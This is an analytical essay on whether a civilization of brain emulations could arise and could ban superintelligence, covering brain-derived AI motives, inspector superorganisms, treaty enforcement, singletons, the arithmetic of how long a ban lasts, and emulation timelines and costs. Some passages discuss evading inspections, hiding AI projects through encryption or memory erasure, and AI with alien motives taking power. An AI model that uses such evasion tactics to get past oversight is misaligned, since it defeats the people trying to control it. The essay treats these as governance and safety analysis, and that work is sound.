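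According to a summary, *Anthropomorphic Reasoning About Neuromorphic AGI Safety* explains that designers of such systems would rely on models of human cognition, so comparisons with human behavior could help them foresee risks. Similarity to humans would therefore have a benefit well before a system was a full copy. But such comparisons could also mislead, because a system that learned like a human but had no compassion might seem familiar for a long time before it did something no ordinary person would do.

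The biggest problem is that the curve treats similarity as a single quantity. Suppose one AI has a close copy of the cortex and an artificial reward system, while another has an ordinary learning algorithm and close copies of the human drives. Both could count as half brainlike, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally safe. The J makes most sense as a prediction about the order in which people will copy parts of the brain. If they start with the parts that make a system capable and leave the drives until last, safety will probably follow something like Eth's curve. If they start with the drives, safety might not fall at all.

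### Emulations that study their own brains

Suppose emulations do come first, and some become neuroscientists. They would have much better data than any biological neuroscientist. Today a researcher can record a few neurons in detail or the whole brain at low resolution. An emulation's operator could record every impulse in the emulated brain without disturbing it. If 86 billion neurons each fire about once per second and each impulse takes eight bytes to store, the recording would grow by about 700 gigabytes per second.

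They could also repeat experiments exactly. After teaching an emulation a card game, researchers could restore it to a state saved before the lesson, which is impossible with a biological person. They could then repeat the lesson with one kind of synaptic change switched off, and again with a different kind switched off. If one copy followed the lesson but had forgotten the game by the next morning, the researchers would learn something about how memories last. As long as the software used the same random numbers in each run, any difference between the copies would come from the change the researchers had made.

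Some supporters of emulation want to use it to develop neuromorphic AI. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes emulations as a tool for studying the computational solutions that nature has found, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere", which would be neuromorphic AI.

Developers could distill an emulation into a new network without understanding how the brain works. They could train the network on the emulation's internal activity as well as on what it says and does. Byrnes distinguishes between what a person knows and how a person works out something new. Developers would have to choose carefully what to record, because an hour of routine work mostly shows what someone knows, and language models already know a great deal. To capture how someone masters a new subject, they might need to record whole months. At the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour, one month at human speed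 costs $29 million, and training would need many such examples. Prices would be far lower in an emulation economy, but a month would still cost hundreds of times as much as an hour.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that even distilled emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, and that emulations are a poor starting point for superintelligence. If so, distillation might produce low-cost imitations of popular workers, but there would still be a reason to build something better.

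Hanson doubts that emulations would soon understand their own brains. He compares the task to reading tangled code that other people wrote. Programmers who inherit such code can run it, stop it and look at every variable, yet they often decide to leave it alone. The brain is presumably harder to understand, because it has no documentation and its parts need not each have a single function. Research on language models supports his doubt, since researchers can read and change every number in these models and repeat any run, but still can't explain most of what happens inside.

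How well the comparison to tangled code holds depends on how much of the code researchers need to understand. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, a short learning algorithm produces most of human intelligence, and the tangled code is largely what each person has learned. Researchers could then ignore that code and look for the algorithm. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate tricks, neuromorphic AI could take a very long time even with perfect data about the brain.

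Byrnes also disagrees with Hanson that people could make emulations without understanding brains. He claims that the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it had to simulate the game's individual transistors. People can play old games on new machines because programmers worked out the games' logic and ignored the transistors. If brains are similar, people will need to understand the brain's algorithms before it is practical to run an emulation. But anyone with that understanding could build neuromorphic AI, so the world might never have emulations without also having neuromorphic AI.

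### Would a brain-derived successor have human motives?

A brain-derived AI would not automatically want what people want. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Byrnes says developers would have to shape its motivations so that it isn't "like a callous sociopath". According to a summary of his revised introduction, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he expects such systems to have explicit reward functions, which are rules that score how well things are going and so determine what the system learns to want. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that reliably makes a powerful AI care about people.

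Emulations would have a great advantage here because each would contain a complete, working set of human drives. Engineers could redesign the cortex and leave the original drives connected to it, without fully understanding those drives. Biological developers who found the cortex's learning algorithm first would have no such set to use.

Drives copied from human brains might not produce human motives, though. People who start with much the same drives can grow up kind or cruel, so much must depend on what they learn and how. A circuit that responds to a crying child needs a signal that a child is crying, and a redesigned cortex might represent children in a form the circuit doesn't respond to. A more intelligent mind might also find ways to satisfy a drive without doing what the drive evolved to encourage, as people do when they take drugs.

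Firms would also face commercial pressure to remove human drives such as hunger, guilt or sympathy if these slowed the work, and a firm already redesigning the cortex could remove them easily.

Whether neuromorphic AI would replace the second transition therefore depends on what its builders kept from the human brain. If the AI had working human drives and people could still predict its behavior from what they know about each other, it would be much like an enhanced emulation, and its values could drift in the same ways. If its builders kept only the learning algorithm, the civilization would have handed power to a mind with unfamiliar motives, which is the danger of the second transition.

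Eth accepts that emulations would make neuromorphic AI easier to build, but suggests that they might be wise enough to avoid it. Because they think quickly, they would not have to wait long for a safer design. At a thousand times human speed, they could do ten years of extra research in less than four days. At five times human speed, the same research would take two years, and a less patient rival could build neuromorphic AI in the meantime.

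Even if the first neuromorphic superintelligence were safe, someone might still want a better design, and each improvement would probably make the system less like a brain. Artificial neural networks began as a simplified model of neurons, but they have already moved far from that model, and most people now regard them as AI built from scratch.

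## Could an emulation civilization ban de novo superintelligence for good?

An emulation civilization could prevent the second transition by banning it permanently. A ban that lasted only until emulations knew how to build a superintelligence safely would delay the transition and might make it safer, but wouldn't prevent it.

Proposals for limiting today's AI show how hard it is to decide when to end a temporary ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty that would stay in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting its restrictions include years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Emulations could adopt the same conditions but would still have to agree on whether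 they had met them.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects people with a stake in such a decision to try to influence it. Companies that stood to profit from AI would work to meet the conditions whether or not the danger had passed, and others might fight to keep the limits after safe development had become possible. In an emulation civilization, this second group would include many workers afraid of losing their jobs to designed minds. If they had enough political power, a temporary ban might never end.

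A permanent ban might still end. Finke notes that under international law, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent. One party may also be able to leave if circumstances change fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw, for example if an outsider gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. "Permanent" therefore describes the founders' intention, which their successors might not share.

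Existing treaties offer little guidance on when a ban should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their exit terms mostly cover members who want to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends limits that last for a fixed period, after which an organization founded at the start would set the conditions for relaxing them. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center.

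Four months' notice would be far too long in a fast emulation economy. If the economy doubled every month, an outsider that began with a sixteenth of the hardware it needed would have all of it when the notice ran out. Its researchers, running at a thousand times human speed, would also have had more than 300 subjective years to prepare.

### What the ban would have to cover

A ban on only de novo AI would probably be the easiest to agree on, because emulations could still enhance themselves and build neuromorphic AI. But both would undermine the ban. Enhanced researchers would be better at designing de novo AI and at hiding the work. Neuromorphic AI would probably become less brainlike with each improvement, until nobody could say whether it was still legal. A law based on origin would also permit the fully rebuilt bookkeeper but forbid a network trained to imitate the original one.

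A permanent ban would therefore have to cover all three, at least above some level of ability. It would forbid people to make themselves much more intelligent, which many emulations would resent more than a ban on machines. It would also restrict science. The draft treaty limits research that contributes to frontier AI or could defeat compliance checks. For emulations, such a rule would cover a lot of neuroscience, including the study of their own brains.

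A temporary ban would have to allow the research that could make it unnecessary. Emulations might license a few closely watched laboratories to do this research and to enhance their researchers moderately, but those researchers would then be the people best able to break the ban.

Ordinary methods of enforcement would work badly. Finke assumes that a treaty would cap the computing power that developers use to train an AI. Such a cap makes sense for biological people, because a large training run needs a data center and data centers are hard to hide. But emulations live in data centers, and the chips that run them could also train an AI. On the 2026 estimate, one emulation needs 20,000 H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, enough for a capable language model, in less than five months.

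Inspectors would therefore learn little from counting chips, since every resident would have enough hardware to break the law. They would need to know what the chips were doing. Even then, illegal enhancement might look like ordinary life, because a thousand copies taking a test could be students on a training course. Finke also expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under a fixed cap, so lawbreakers would need less hardware every year.

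### Police who start each day afresh

Shulman suggests a police force that could inspect people this closely and would be hard to corrupt. Its officers would form a superorganism, a group of copies of one emulation whose members accept deletion for shared aims. The organizers would choose a suitable person, test the emulation's loyalties and staff the whole force with copies from one saved state. Each copy would be too short-lived to become corrupt or disillusioned, as human officers sometimes do over a career. Shulman thinks there might be one officer for every other resident.

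The organizers could probably find volunteers. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. An officer would have to accept a little more, because the surviving copies would not remember the officer's last day.

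The force would also lose what its officers learned. An officer who discovered a new way of hiding a training run could leave a note for the next copy, but skill is harder to write down. The organizers would therefore have to let one copy learn for longer from time to time, test it again and save it as the new template. Each time, the copy's values might also change in ways the tests missed.

Suppose they updated the template every ten subjective years. A force running at a thousand times human speed would go through 10,000 updates in a calendar century. For a 90 percent chance that none of them went badly wrong, the risk per update would have to be below about 1 in 95,000. At five times human speed, there would be only 50 updates, and a risk of 1 in 475 would be low enough.

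Copies also share blind spots. If a disguised AI project has a 10 percent chance of fooling any one inspector, it will fool all three of a group of independent inspectors one time in a thousand. But three copies of one inspector in the same state would mostly make the same mistake, so the chance would stay close to 10 percent. A cheat who stole a copy could also try thousands of disguises on it before the real inspection. A force drawn from dozens of different people would reduce both problems, though the organizers would have to test every one of them.

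Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow as large as Shulman expects. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that people share values closely only on small scales, more within a firm than within a nation. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to combine. A superorganism could avoid this by allowing only short-lived copies of one central mind, but it would then innovate less. Hanson also thinks contracts and property rights would bring most of the benefits more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay.

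These are good reasons to doubt that a single lineage would take over the economy. They matter less for a police force, which needs loyalty more than originality, at least while lawbreakers rarely try anything new.

### Treaties between rivals

A ban would have to bind rival states as well as their citizens. Rivals could not check each other's intentions by reading brain scans, but Shulman proposes an arrangement in which each state would need to trust only copies of its own emulations.

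Suppose a different superorganism governs each of two hostile states. They could form inspection teams with members from both states and run each team inside an open-source program that prevented tampering. All the inspectors would see the same sensory feeds, and any one of them could raise the alarm alone. The teams would observe and test everyone in both states. To stop them from passing on military secrets, the program would allow only short, public messages, and the inspectors would regularly revert to earlier saved versions of themselves, forgetting what they had seen.

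In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how a leader might beat a reliable lie detector. She could order a secret AI project, tell her subordinates to hide it even from her, and then erase her memory of the order. Biological people may one day be able to do this, but an emulation would only have to restore a backup made before she gave the order. Bostrom's remedy is to test officials regularly for any intention to cheat. The tests would have to begin before anyone had a chance to set up such a scheme unobserved.

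Shulman's teams would test the subordinates too, which makes this trick harder. But the teams would still have to find everyone involved, and Bostrom warns that digital minds could design a new AI in encrypted form and leave little physical trace.

Detecting a violation might not be enough anyway. Many treaties deter cheating because a state that cheats loses the benefits of the agreement when the others withdraw. But a state that had built a superintelligence might no longer care what the others did. Bostrom concludes that enforcing treaties about such vital interests would require an agency strong enough to overrule any of the parties.

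### Why enforcement leads to a singleton

Such an agency would in effect be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, since a democratic world federation could have the same powers.

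A permanent ban would probably require a singleton. In *Link Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, an online discussion, a commenter imagined a commission that would break up any power large enough to unify the world. Shulman replied that the commission would itself be a singleton, because it could overcome any local challenge. An agency that could stop even the strongest state from building superintelligence would be a singleton for the same reason.

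In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a singleton might form after a first transition if a second breakthrough gave a leading power a decisive advantage. Research might be so fast by then that a lead of a few days would be enough, unless rivals could copy the breakthrough just as quickly. But his main example of such a breakthrough is emulations developing self-improving AI, so this singleton would form too late to prevent the second transition.

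Rivals could also create a singleton by treaty, to avoid wars and a rush towards more advanced AI. They might quarrel over how to divide the benefits. A party whose agreement was essential could irrevocably commit to refusing any deal that gave it less than 99 percent of the gains, and the others could commit to refusing unfair offers. Bostrom sees no clear reason why this bargaining would take long if it was ever going to succeed. Hanson's doubts about shared values also matter less for a treaty, because the parties can keep their own values.

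Until a singleton existed, a state that enforced a ban alone would be at a disadvantage. If two states started with equal economies, and one spent so much on inspectors that its economy doubled every two months instead of every month, its rival's economy would be 64 times as large after a year. A smaller police force would slow growth less, but a ban on enhancement could slow it too. Shulman thinks states might abandon such regulations to avoid falling behind, or an unregulated state might impose its own values on them, perhaps by force.

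The threat of retaliation might not deter a superorganism from attacking. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would regard that as a disaster, but members of a superorganism might see it as no worse than the usual deletions, since they could replace their losses once they had built new hardware.

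Competition would also change the emulations themselves. Shulman thinks they would plausibly try to create a singleton if they could, partly to escape competitive pressure, but that selection might give them inhuman values first. A ban would then protect the values that had won the competition. Because such drift builds up with each generation, a treaty signed early would preserve much more of their human values than one signed late. Shulman advises selecting, testing and educating the first emulations carefully, so that people with good values are there to form the singleton.

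### How long a ban would last

In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan challenged Hanson's hope that emulations will leave humans' property alone. Caplan argued that emulations would think so fast that they would live through millennia in a single human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent.

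Caplan's figures imply about 100 generations a year, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.61. The result depends heavily on speed. With 25-year generations, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would go through 40 generations a year, and the yearly risk would be 18 percent. At five times human speed, they would go through a fifth of a generation a year, and the risk would be 0.1 percent. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

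The same method works for a ban. If the ban has a constant chance p of failing in each subjective year, and emulations run at s times human speed, its chance of lasting T calendar years is (1 − p)ˢᵀ. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, p can be at most about 0.00105/s.

| Speed | Subjective years in a calendar century | Highest failure rate per subjective year for a 90% chance of lasting the century | Calendar years to an even chance of failure if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
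|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 | 1 in 950 | 6,900 |
| 5 times | 500 | 1 in 4,700 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 times | 100,000 | 1 in 950,000 | 7 |

At a thousand times human speed, then, the failure rate would have to be about one in a million per subjective year. At five times human speed, about one in 5,000 would be enough. Even an institution that has lasted two thousand years is not good evidence for a rate as low as one in a million, because it could easily have lasted that long with a rate of one in several thousand.

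Subjective time isn't always the right measure of how long a ban would last. Faster emulations would come up with plots and new ways to cheat sooner, but earthquakes, elections among biological humans and the building of new chip factories would not speed up nearly as much. If most threats to the ban came from outside the emulations' own society, a fast civilization might keep it for almost as many calendar years as a slow one.

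Speed matters less for a temporary ban, because fast emulations would also finish their safety research sooner. Suppose they needed 1,000 subjective years of research. For a 90 percent chance of finishing before the ban failed, the ban's failure rate could be as high as 1 in 9,500 per subjective year at any speed. The work would take one calendar year at a thousand times human speed and 200 years at five times. Experiments that depended on slow equipment would take longer, but a temporary ban would still be much easier to sustain than a permanent one.

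Digital societies might achieve very low failure rates. According to *Weak point in most important century*, a society could remain stable for billions of years if enough of it were digital. It could store several copies of anything important and use them to reverse any change. If each of three copies of a law has a 1 percent chance of corruption between checks, a majority will be corrupted at only 0.03 percent of checks. With nine copies, the chance falls to about 1 in 80 million.

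Those figures hold only if the errors are independent. Copying protects a law against random damage, but it won't help if every copy of the same judge accepts the same clever argument. It also can't stop the people who control the checking system from deciding to change the law.

### When the failure rate changes

If the ban's failure rate stays constant, however low it is, the ban will eventually fail. To have a real chance of lasting forever, the ban needs a failure rate that keeps falling. Suppose the rate starts at 1 in 1,000 per subjective year and halves every 100 subjective years, as inspectors improve and the last opponents give up. The ban then has about an 87 percent chance of never failing. At a thousand times human speed, most of the danger would come in the first few calendar months.

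But the ban's failure rate could also rise, because hardware gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. If a civilization runs at five times human speed and the rate stays at 1 in 10,000 per subjective year, the ban has a 95 percent chance of lasting a century. If the rate starts there but doubles every ten calendar years, the ban has an 80 percent chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 0.1 percent chance of lasting 100. The ban's success in its first few decades would look reassuring, but it would be very weak evidence that the ban would survive the next few.

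We also wouldn't know the ban's failure rate in advance, and averaging the possible rates can be badly misleading. Suppose emulations run at a thousand times human speed, so a calendar century is 100,000 subjective years, and the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million per subjective year. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which would give the ban almost no chance of lasting the century. But its chance is actually about 45 percent, because the lower rate is as likely as the higher one, and at the lower rate the ban has about a 90 percent chance of lasting.

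A bad ban of this kind would usually fail within a few calendar years. A ban that had lasted ten years would almost certainly be a good one, with about a 91 percent chance of lasting another 90 years. This is encouraging, provided that nobody has secretly broken the ban.

### Who controls the inspectors

A ban that almost never fails would be frightening if the wrong people controlled its enforcement. Shulman acknowledges that the same police could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

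Caplan's work on totalitarianism suggests why a ban might be permanent. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he argues that totalitarian regimes last only if they solve the problem of succession. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall behind, and those leaders may lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that makes succession easier and about movement towards world government. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that Caplan thinks better surveillance and ways of engineering people's behavior could also make such regimes more stable.

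Shulman's system would supply most of these conditions. The singleton would be a world government with no outside rivals, and its inspectors could watch everyone. A ruler could solve the succession problem by handing over to a younger copy of himself. His supporters could stay loyal too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* describes a regime that saves a perfectly loyal AI and keeps replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Without competing states, a world constitution protected by such methods could last an extremely long time.

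The arithmetic for how long a ban would last also applies to a tyranny. A regime with a 90 percent chance of surviving each century has an even chance of lasting about 660 years. Subjects running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as 660,000 years.

The system could also protect people's privacy better than ordinary police do. An inspector who searched someone's files and found no illegal AI could report only that and forget everything else. But a government could use the same inspectors to look for forbidden opinions just by changing their instructions. Much would depend on who could alter the saved template and whether several independent groups had to approve any change.

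Even a free society might make the ban too hard to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. Emulations might use such a commitment to stop their successors from weakening the ban, but their successors then couldn't lift it even if they found a safe way to build superintelligence.

### One dangerous step or a continuing danger

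The second transition is dangerous, but if it goes well, a superintelligence with good values could prevent anyone else from building a bad one. A ban replaces this single danger with one that lasts as long as the ban. Somebody could break it in any year, and a group that does will probably be working in secret and in a hurry.

Suppose a careful second transition has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, while one that follows a broken ban has a 50 percent chance. A ban with a 90 percent chance of surviving each century is much safer at first, with a 5 percent chance of disaster in the first hundred years. The cumulative chance of disaster passes the careful transition's 10 percent after about 210 years and reaches 33 percent after a thousand. These figures leave out the chance of tyranny, and including it would make the ban look worse. They also assume that the careful transition never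 becomes safer.

A temporary ban gives people time to make that transition safer. With the same figures, each extra calendar year under the ban adds about 0.04 percentage points of risk, so waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research removes more than that. Early on, it probably would, especially if thousands of fast emulations worked on the problem. Later, researchers might run out of useful ideas. The safest time to lift the ban would be when another year of research would remove only 0.04 points, even if some danger remained. The officials who had to judge when that point had come might depend on the ban for their power, which would give them a reason to keep extending it.

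## What if AI arrives before emulations?

An emulation civilization would probably need a ban on de novo AI before it could exist. AI is likely to reach human level well before anyone can emulate a person. If nobody restrains it after that, it will probably go on to superintelligence, and any later emulations will live in a world that already contains one. Emulations would face the choice of whether to build superintelligence only if people stopped AI development and kept it stopped while they learned to emulate brains and built an economy around the results.

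### Worms, flies and mice

Nobody has made a faithful emulation of any animal. Every attempt to emulate even the worm *C. elegans* has failed, although it has only 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* identifies a 2024 model of this worm, BAAIWorm, as the most advanced simulation of a whole animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it represents 136 of the neurons in fine detail and moves a simulated body in a realistic zigzag. The model's synapses never change, so it can't learn, whereas real worms learn which smells go with food.

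Research on the worm has also shown how much a wiring diagram leaves out. One team activated neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the diagram, because neurons also influence each other with chemicals they release outside the synapses.

Models of the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons, have produced more impressive results. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 model that gives every neuron the same settings. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which the modelers found by trial and error. Even this crude model responded to sugar much as a real fly's feeding circuits do. But the essay for Asimov Press points out that the modelers had to silence most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering. Their simulated fly also did not fly, socialize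 or learn.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a fly brain model walking and grooming in a simulated body, though the model cannot form memories (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). In September, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries signals to the body (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, 2026). Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games.

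Mineault looked at how these demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said that it had overlearned a single track and couldn't play others. Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, and that program could produce most of the behavior. The wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells.

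Work on mammals is much further behind. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped down to the synapse is a cubic millimeter, about 0.2 percent of the whole. Researchers have scanned a similarly sized piece of human brain, less than a millionth of the whole, but had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons by the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The wiring in the 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons mentioned earlier was a guess based on an MRI scan of one of its authors, so the simulation was more a test of the computers than of anyone's understanding of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

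### Scanning a person

At current speeds, photographing every synapse in a human brain would take one electron microscope about 190,000 years, or 190,000 microscopes one year, at a cost of roughly $100 billion. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry.

Expansion microscopy may be a better method. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to 16 to 24 times its original width, so ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses and antibodies can mark particular proteins. The best current version would need about 900,000 microscope-years. The 2026 analysis estimates that faster optics could reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years, at a cost of about $4 billion. But those optics don't yet have the resolution to trace dense wiring, and nobody has combined them with the right way of preparing tissue.

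The scan destroys the brain. If engineers found out afterwards that they should have marked one more protein, they couldn't scan that brain again. They would therefore want to scan, emulate and test at least one mouse before they scanned a person.

The rules by which neurons change over hours and days may be even harder to discover, and emulations could not learn without them. Microscopes that show the necessary detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can image the same synapse twice. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, kill them at set times and examine their molecules. A million such measurements would cost around $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion. No one knows how many they would need.

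### Two sets of dates

Max Schons, who led the work on Zanichelli and colleagues' report, writes in the essay for Asimov Press that a well-tested emulation of a fly or a young fish could exist within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These dates are optimistic, and Schons allows that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

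The first human emulation would probably also combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human. Copying a particular person's memories and personality would take longer still.

Other estimates are later. Anders Sandberg, who wrote an influential 2008 roadmap for emulation with Bostrom, tried to forecast its arrival in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) by running a model many times with randomly chosen inputs. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives his median date as 2064.

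Most forecasts for AGI are earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power put it in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. The median answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047, about when Schons hopes for a human emulation. But that survey dates from 2023, and its median was 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey. Todd found that forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. For both to arrive in the late 2040s, AI progress would have to slow down a great deal and emulation research would have to go very well.

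### A year after AGI

AGI could itself speed up emulation research. It could trace neurons in the images, choose better experiments and write better simulations, but it couldn't make cells grow much faster. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the remaining steps would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

| Step | What limits the speed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons change over time | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature | 3–12 |
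| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | Each mistake costs weeks or months | 2–4 |
| Scan a human brain | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks | 2–4 |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order, and together they take 7 to 20 months. In the analysis, the most optimistic total is about six months, with some $10 billion of equipment, and more than a year is realistic. A cautious team might add a monkey before the first human.

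Neuron growth and tissue preparation are the most solid parts of this estimate. The weakest part is the claim that even a superintelligence probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain. The analysis supports this claim by pointing out how much fine detail a brain contains and how badly every known method of scanning a living brain performs. The argument is reasonable, but its author admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives.

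A delay of one year would matter little if AI stopped improving in the meantime. But in an open race, the AI that helped make the first emulation would have improved a great deal by the time the emulation was ready. An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would have to compete with that AI for work. According to the analysis, emulations would have no role in the transition to superintelligence unless a global moratorium holds AI back.

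### The 1 percent

The analysis then estimates whether spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI arrives is worthwhile. It gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would make the world safer in a way that nothing cheaper could. If they would be useful, it gives a 10 percent chance that world politics would allow a moratorium. The chance that emulations are useful and a moratorium holds is therefore 1 percent.

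Suppose the first emulation takes T months to make under the moratorium, and the extra money makes it ready Δ months sooner. That helps only if the moratorium collapses in between. A very stable moratorium would last until the later date anyway, and a very unstable one would collapse before the earlier date. If the chance of collapse is h per month, the chance that the extra speed makes the difference is about

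hΔ × e^(−hT).

This is highest when h = 1/T, meaning the moratorium lasts on average as long as the work. The analysis sets T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, or about nine days. The maximum is then 0.9 percent, but the analysis uses 0.3 percent because the timing is unlikely to be perfect. It also assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The $100 million therefore reduces the overall risk by 0.3 percent of 1 percent of 10 points, or three chances in a million.

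Most of these inputs are guesses. The speed of microscopes and the time neurons take to mature are based on measurements, but both 10 percent figures, the 10-point benefit, the rate of collapse and the nine days are judgments. The nine days depend on how much of today's research would still be useful once AGI took over. The chance of the favorable world would be 9 percent if both probabilities were 30 percent, and about 0.1 percent if both were 3 percent. The framework is "deliberately very stylized", according to the analysis.

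The chance of an emulation civilization could be higher or lower than the 1 percent. People might make emulations during a moratorium even if emulations did nothing for safety, because some people would want to escape death and firms would want workers to replace the AI they had lost. But a civilization needs far more than one emulation. The analysis estimates that the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 is equivalent to 40 million H100s, which could run only 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. A million emulations would need 500 times as many chips, which would take about seven more years at the growth rate the analysis uses for 2025 to 2027.

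So the moratorium might have to last eight years, including a year to make the first emulation. If its chance of collapse is the same every month, its prospects depend on its average lifetime like this:

| Average lifetime of such a moratorium | Chance of lasting 1 year (first emulation) | Chance of lasting 8 years (a million emulations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 0.03% |
| 5 years | 82% | 20% |
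| 20 years | 95% | 67% |
| 75 years | 99% | 90% |

Cheaper emulations would shorten the eight-year estimate. But the estimate also assumes that chip factories keep expanding at full speed, which a moratorium on AI might well forbid.

The best-known proposals of 2026 for slowing AI are far weaker than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimates that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The draft treaty discussed earlier has open-ended limits, which are much closer to what an emulation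 civilization would need.

### A crash program

If people spent enough, they might get emulations without AGI's help. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, has proposed a plan that he thinks might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. One attraction is that emulated safety researchers could work faster than biological ones. He discusses the plan with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the host in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue.

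Davidad estimates the cost of the microscopes during the conversation. The brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimeters. Expanding them elevenfold in each direction gives 1.9 cubic meters of gel, and one microscope can image about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic meters per second. Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. Sandberg replies that mass production would make them much cheaper. If the price fell by a fifth with each doubling of output, the last ones would cost 1.4 percent as much as the first.

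This plan needs six million microscope-years, about 375 times the 2026 estimate for expansion microscopy with faster optics. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about microscope speed, and its size shows how uncertain the microscope time needed for scanning still is.

A much cheaper option is to use powerful X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, which could scan a brain in ten years with about $3 billion of equipment. However, X-rays can't distinguish many kinds of protein. This would therefore work only if researchers could infer which proteins a synapse contains from its size and shape, and davidad thinks they would need to use the slower method on some samples to find out whether they can.

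Davidad himself worries most about the proteins in nerve cell membranes. He argues that fast thinking must happen in the synapses and membranes, because people react within a fraction of a second and chemicals diffuse too slowly to play much part. But membranes contain at least dozens of different proteins that affect how a cell responds, and microscopists would have to label each kind separately. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that this will be a serious obstacle.

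Sandberg is more worried about how the parts of the research would fit together. When a simulation disagrees with the living tissue, the fault could be in the software, the scan, the experiment or something nobody thought to measure. A team could adjust its model until it fit the data and still have the wrong model. Davidad suggests practicing on organoids, tiny pieces of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory, because researchers could record a living one and then scan it. This would help, although an organoid does nothing that would show whether its emulation worked. Thiergart adds that small pieces of brain may behave differently without signals from the rest of it, and that supporting cells called glia may affect how synapses change.

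One reader raised what may be the most serious objection. We can infer from fast reactions what the brain needs to respond within three seconds, but most of what people care about takes minutes or longer and may depend on slower changes in the synapses. An emulation without those changes could do what the person already knew how to do but might not be able to think anything through. The dialogue leaves open whether an upload would resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories.

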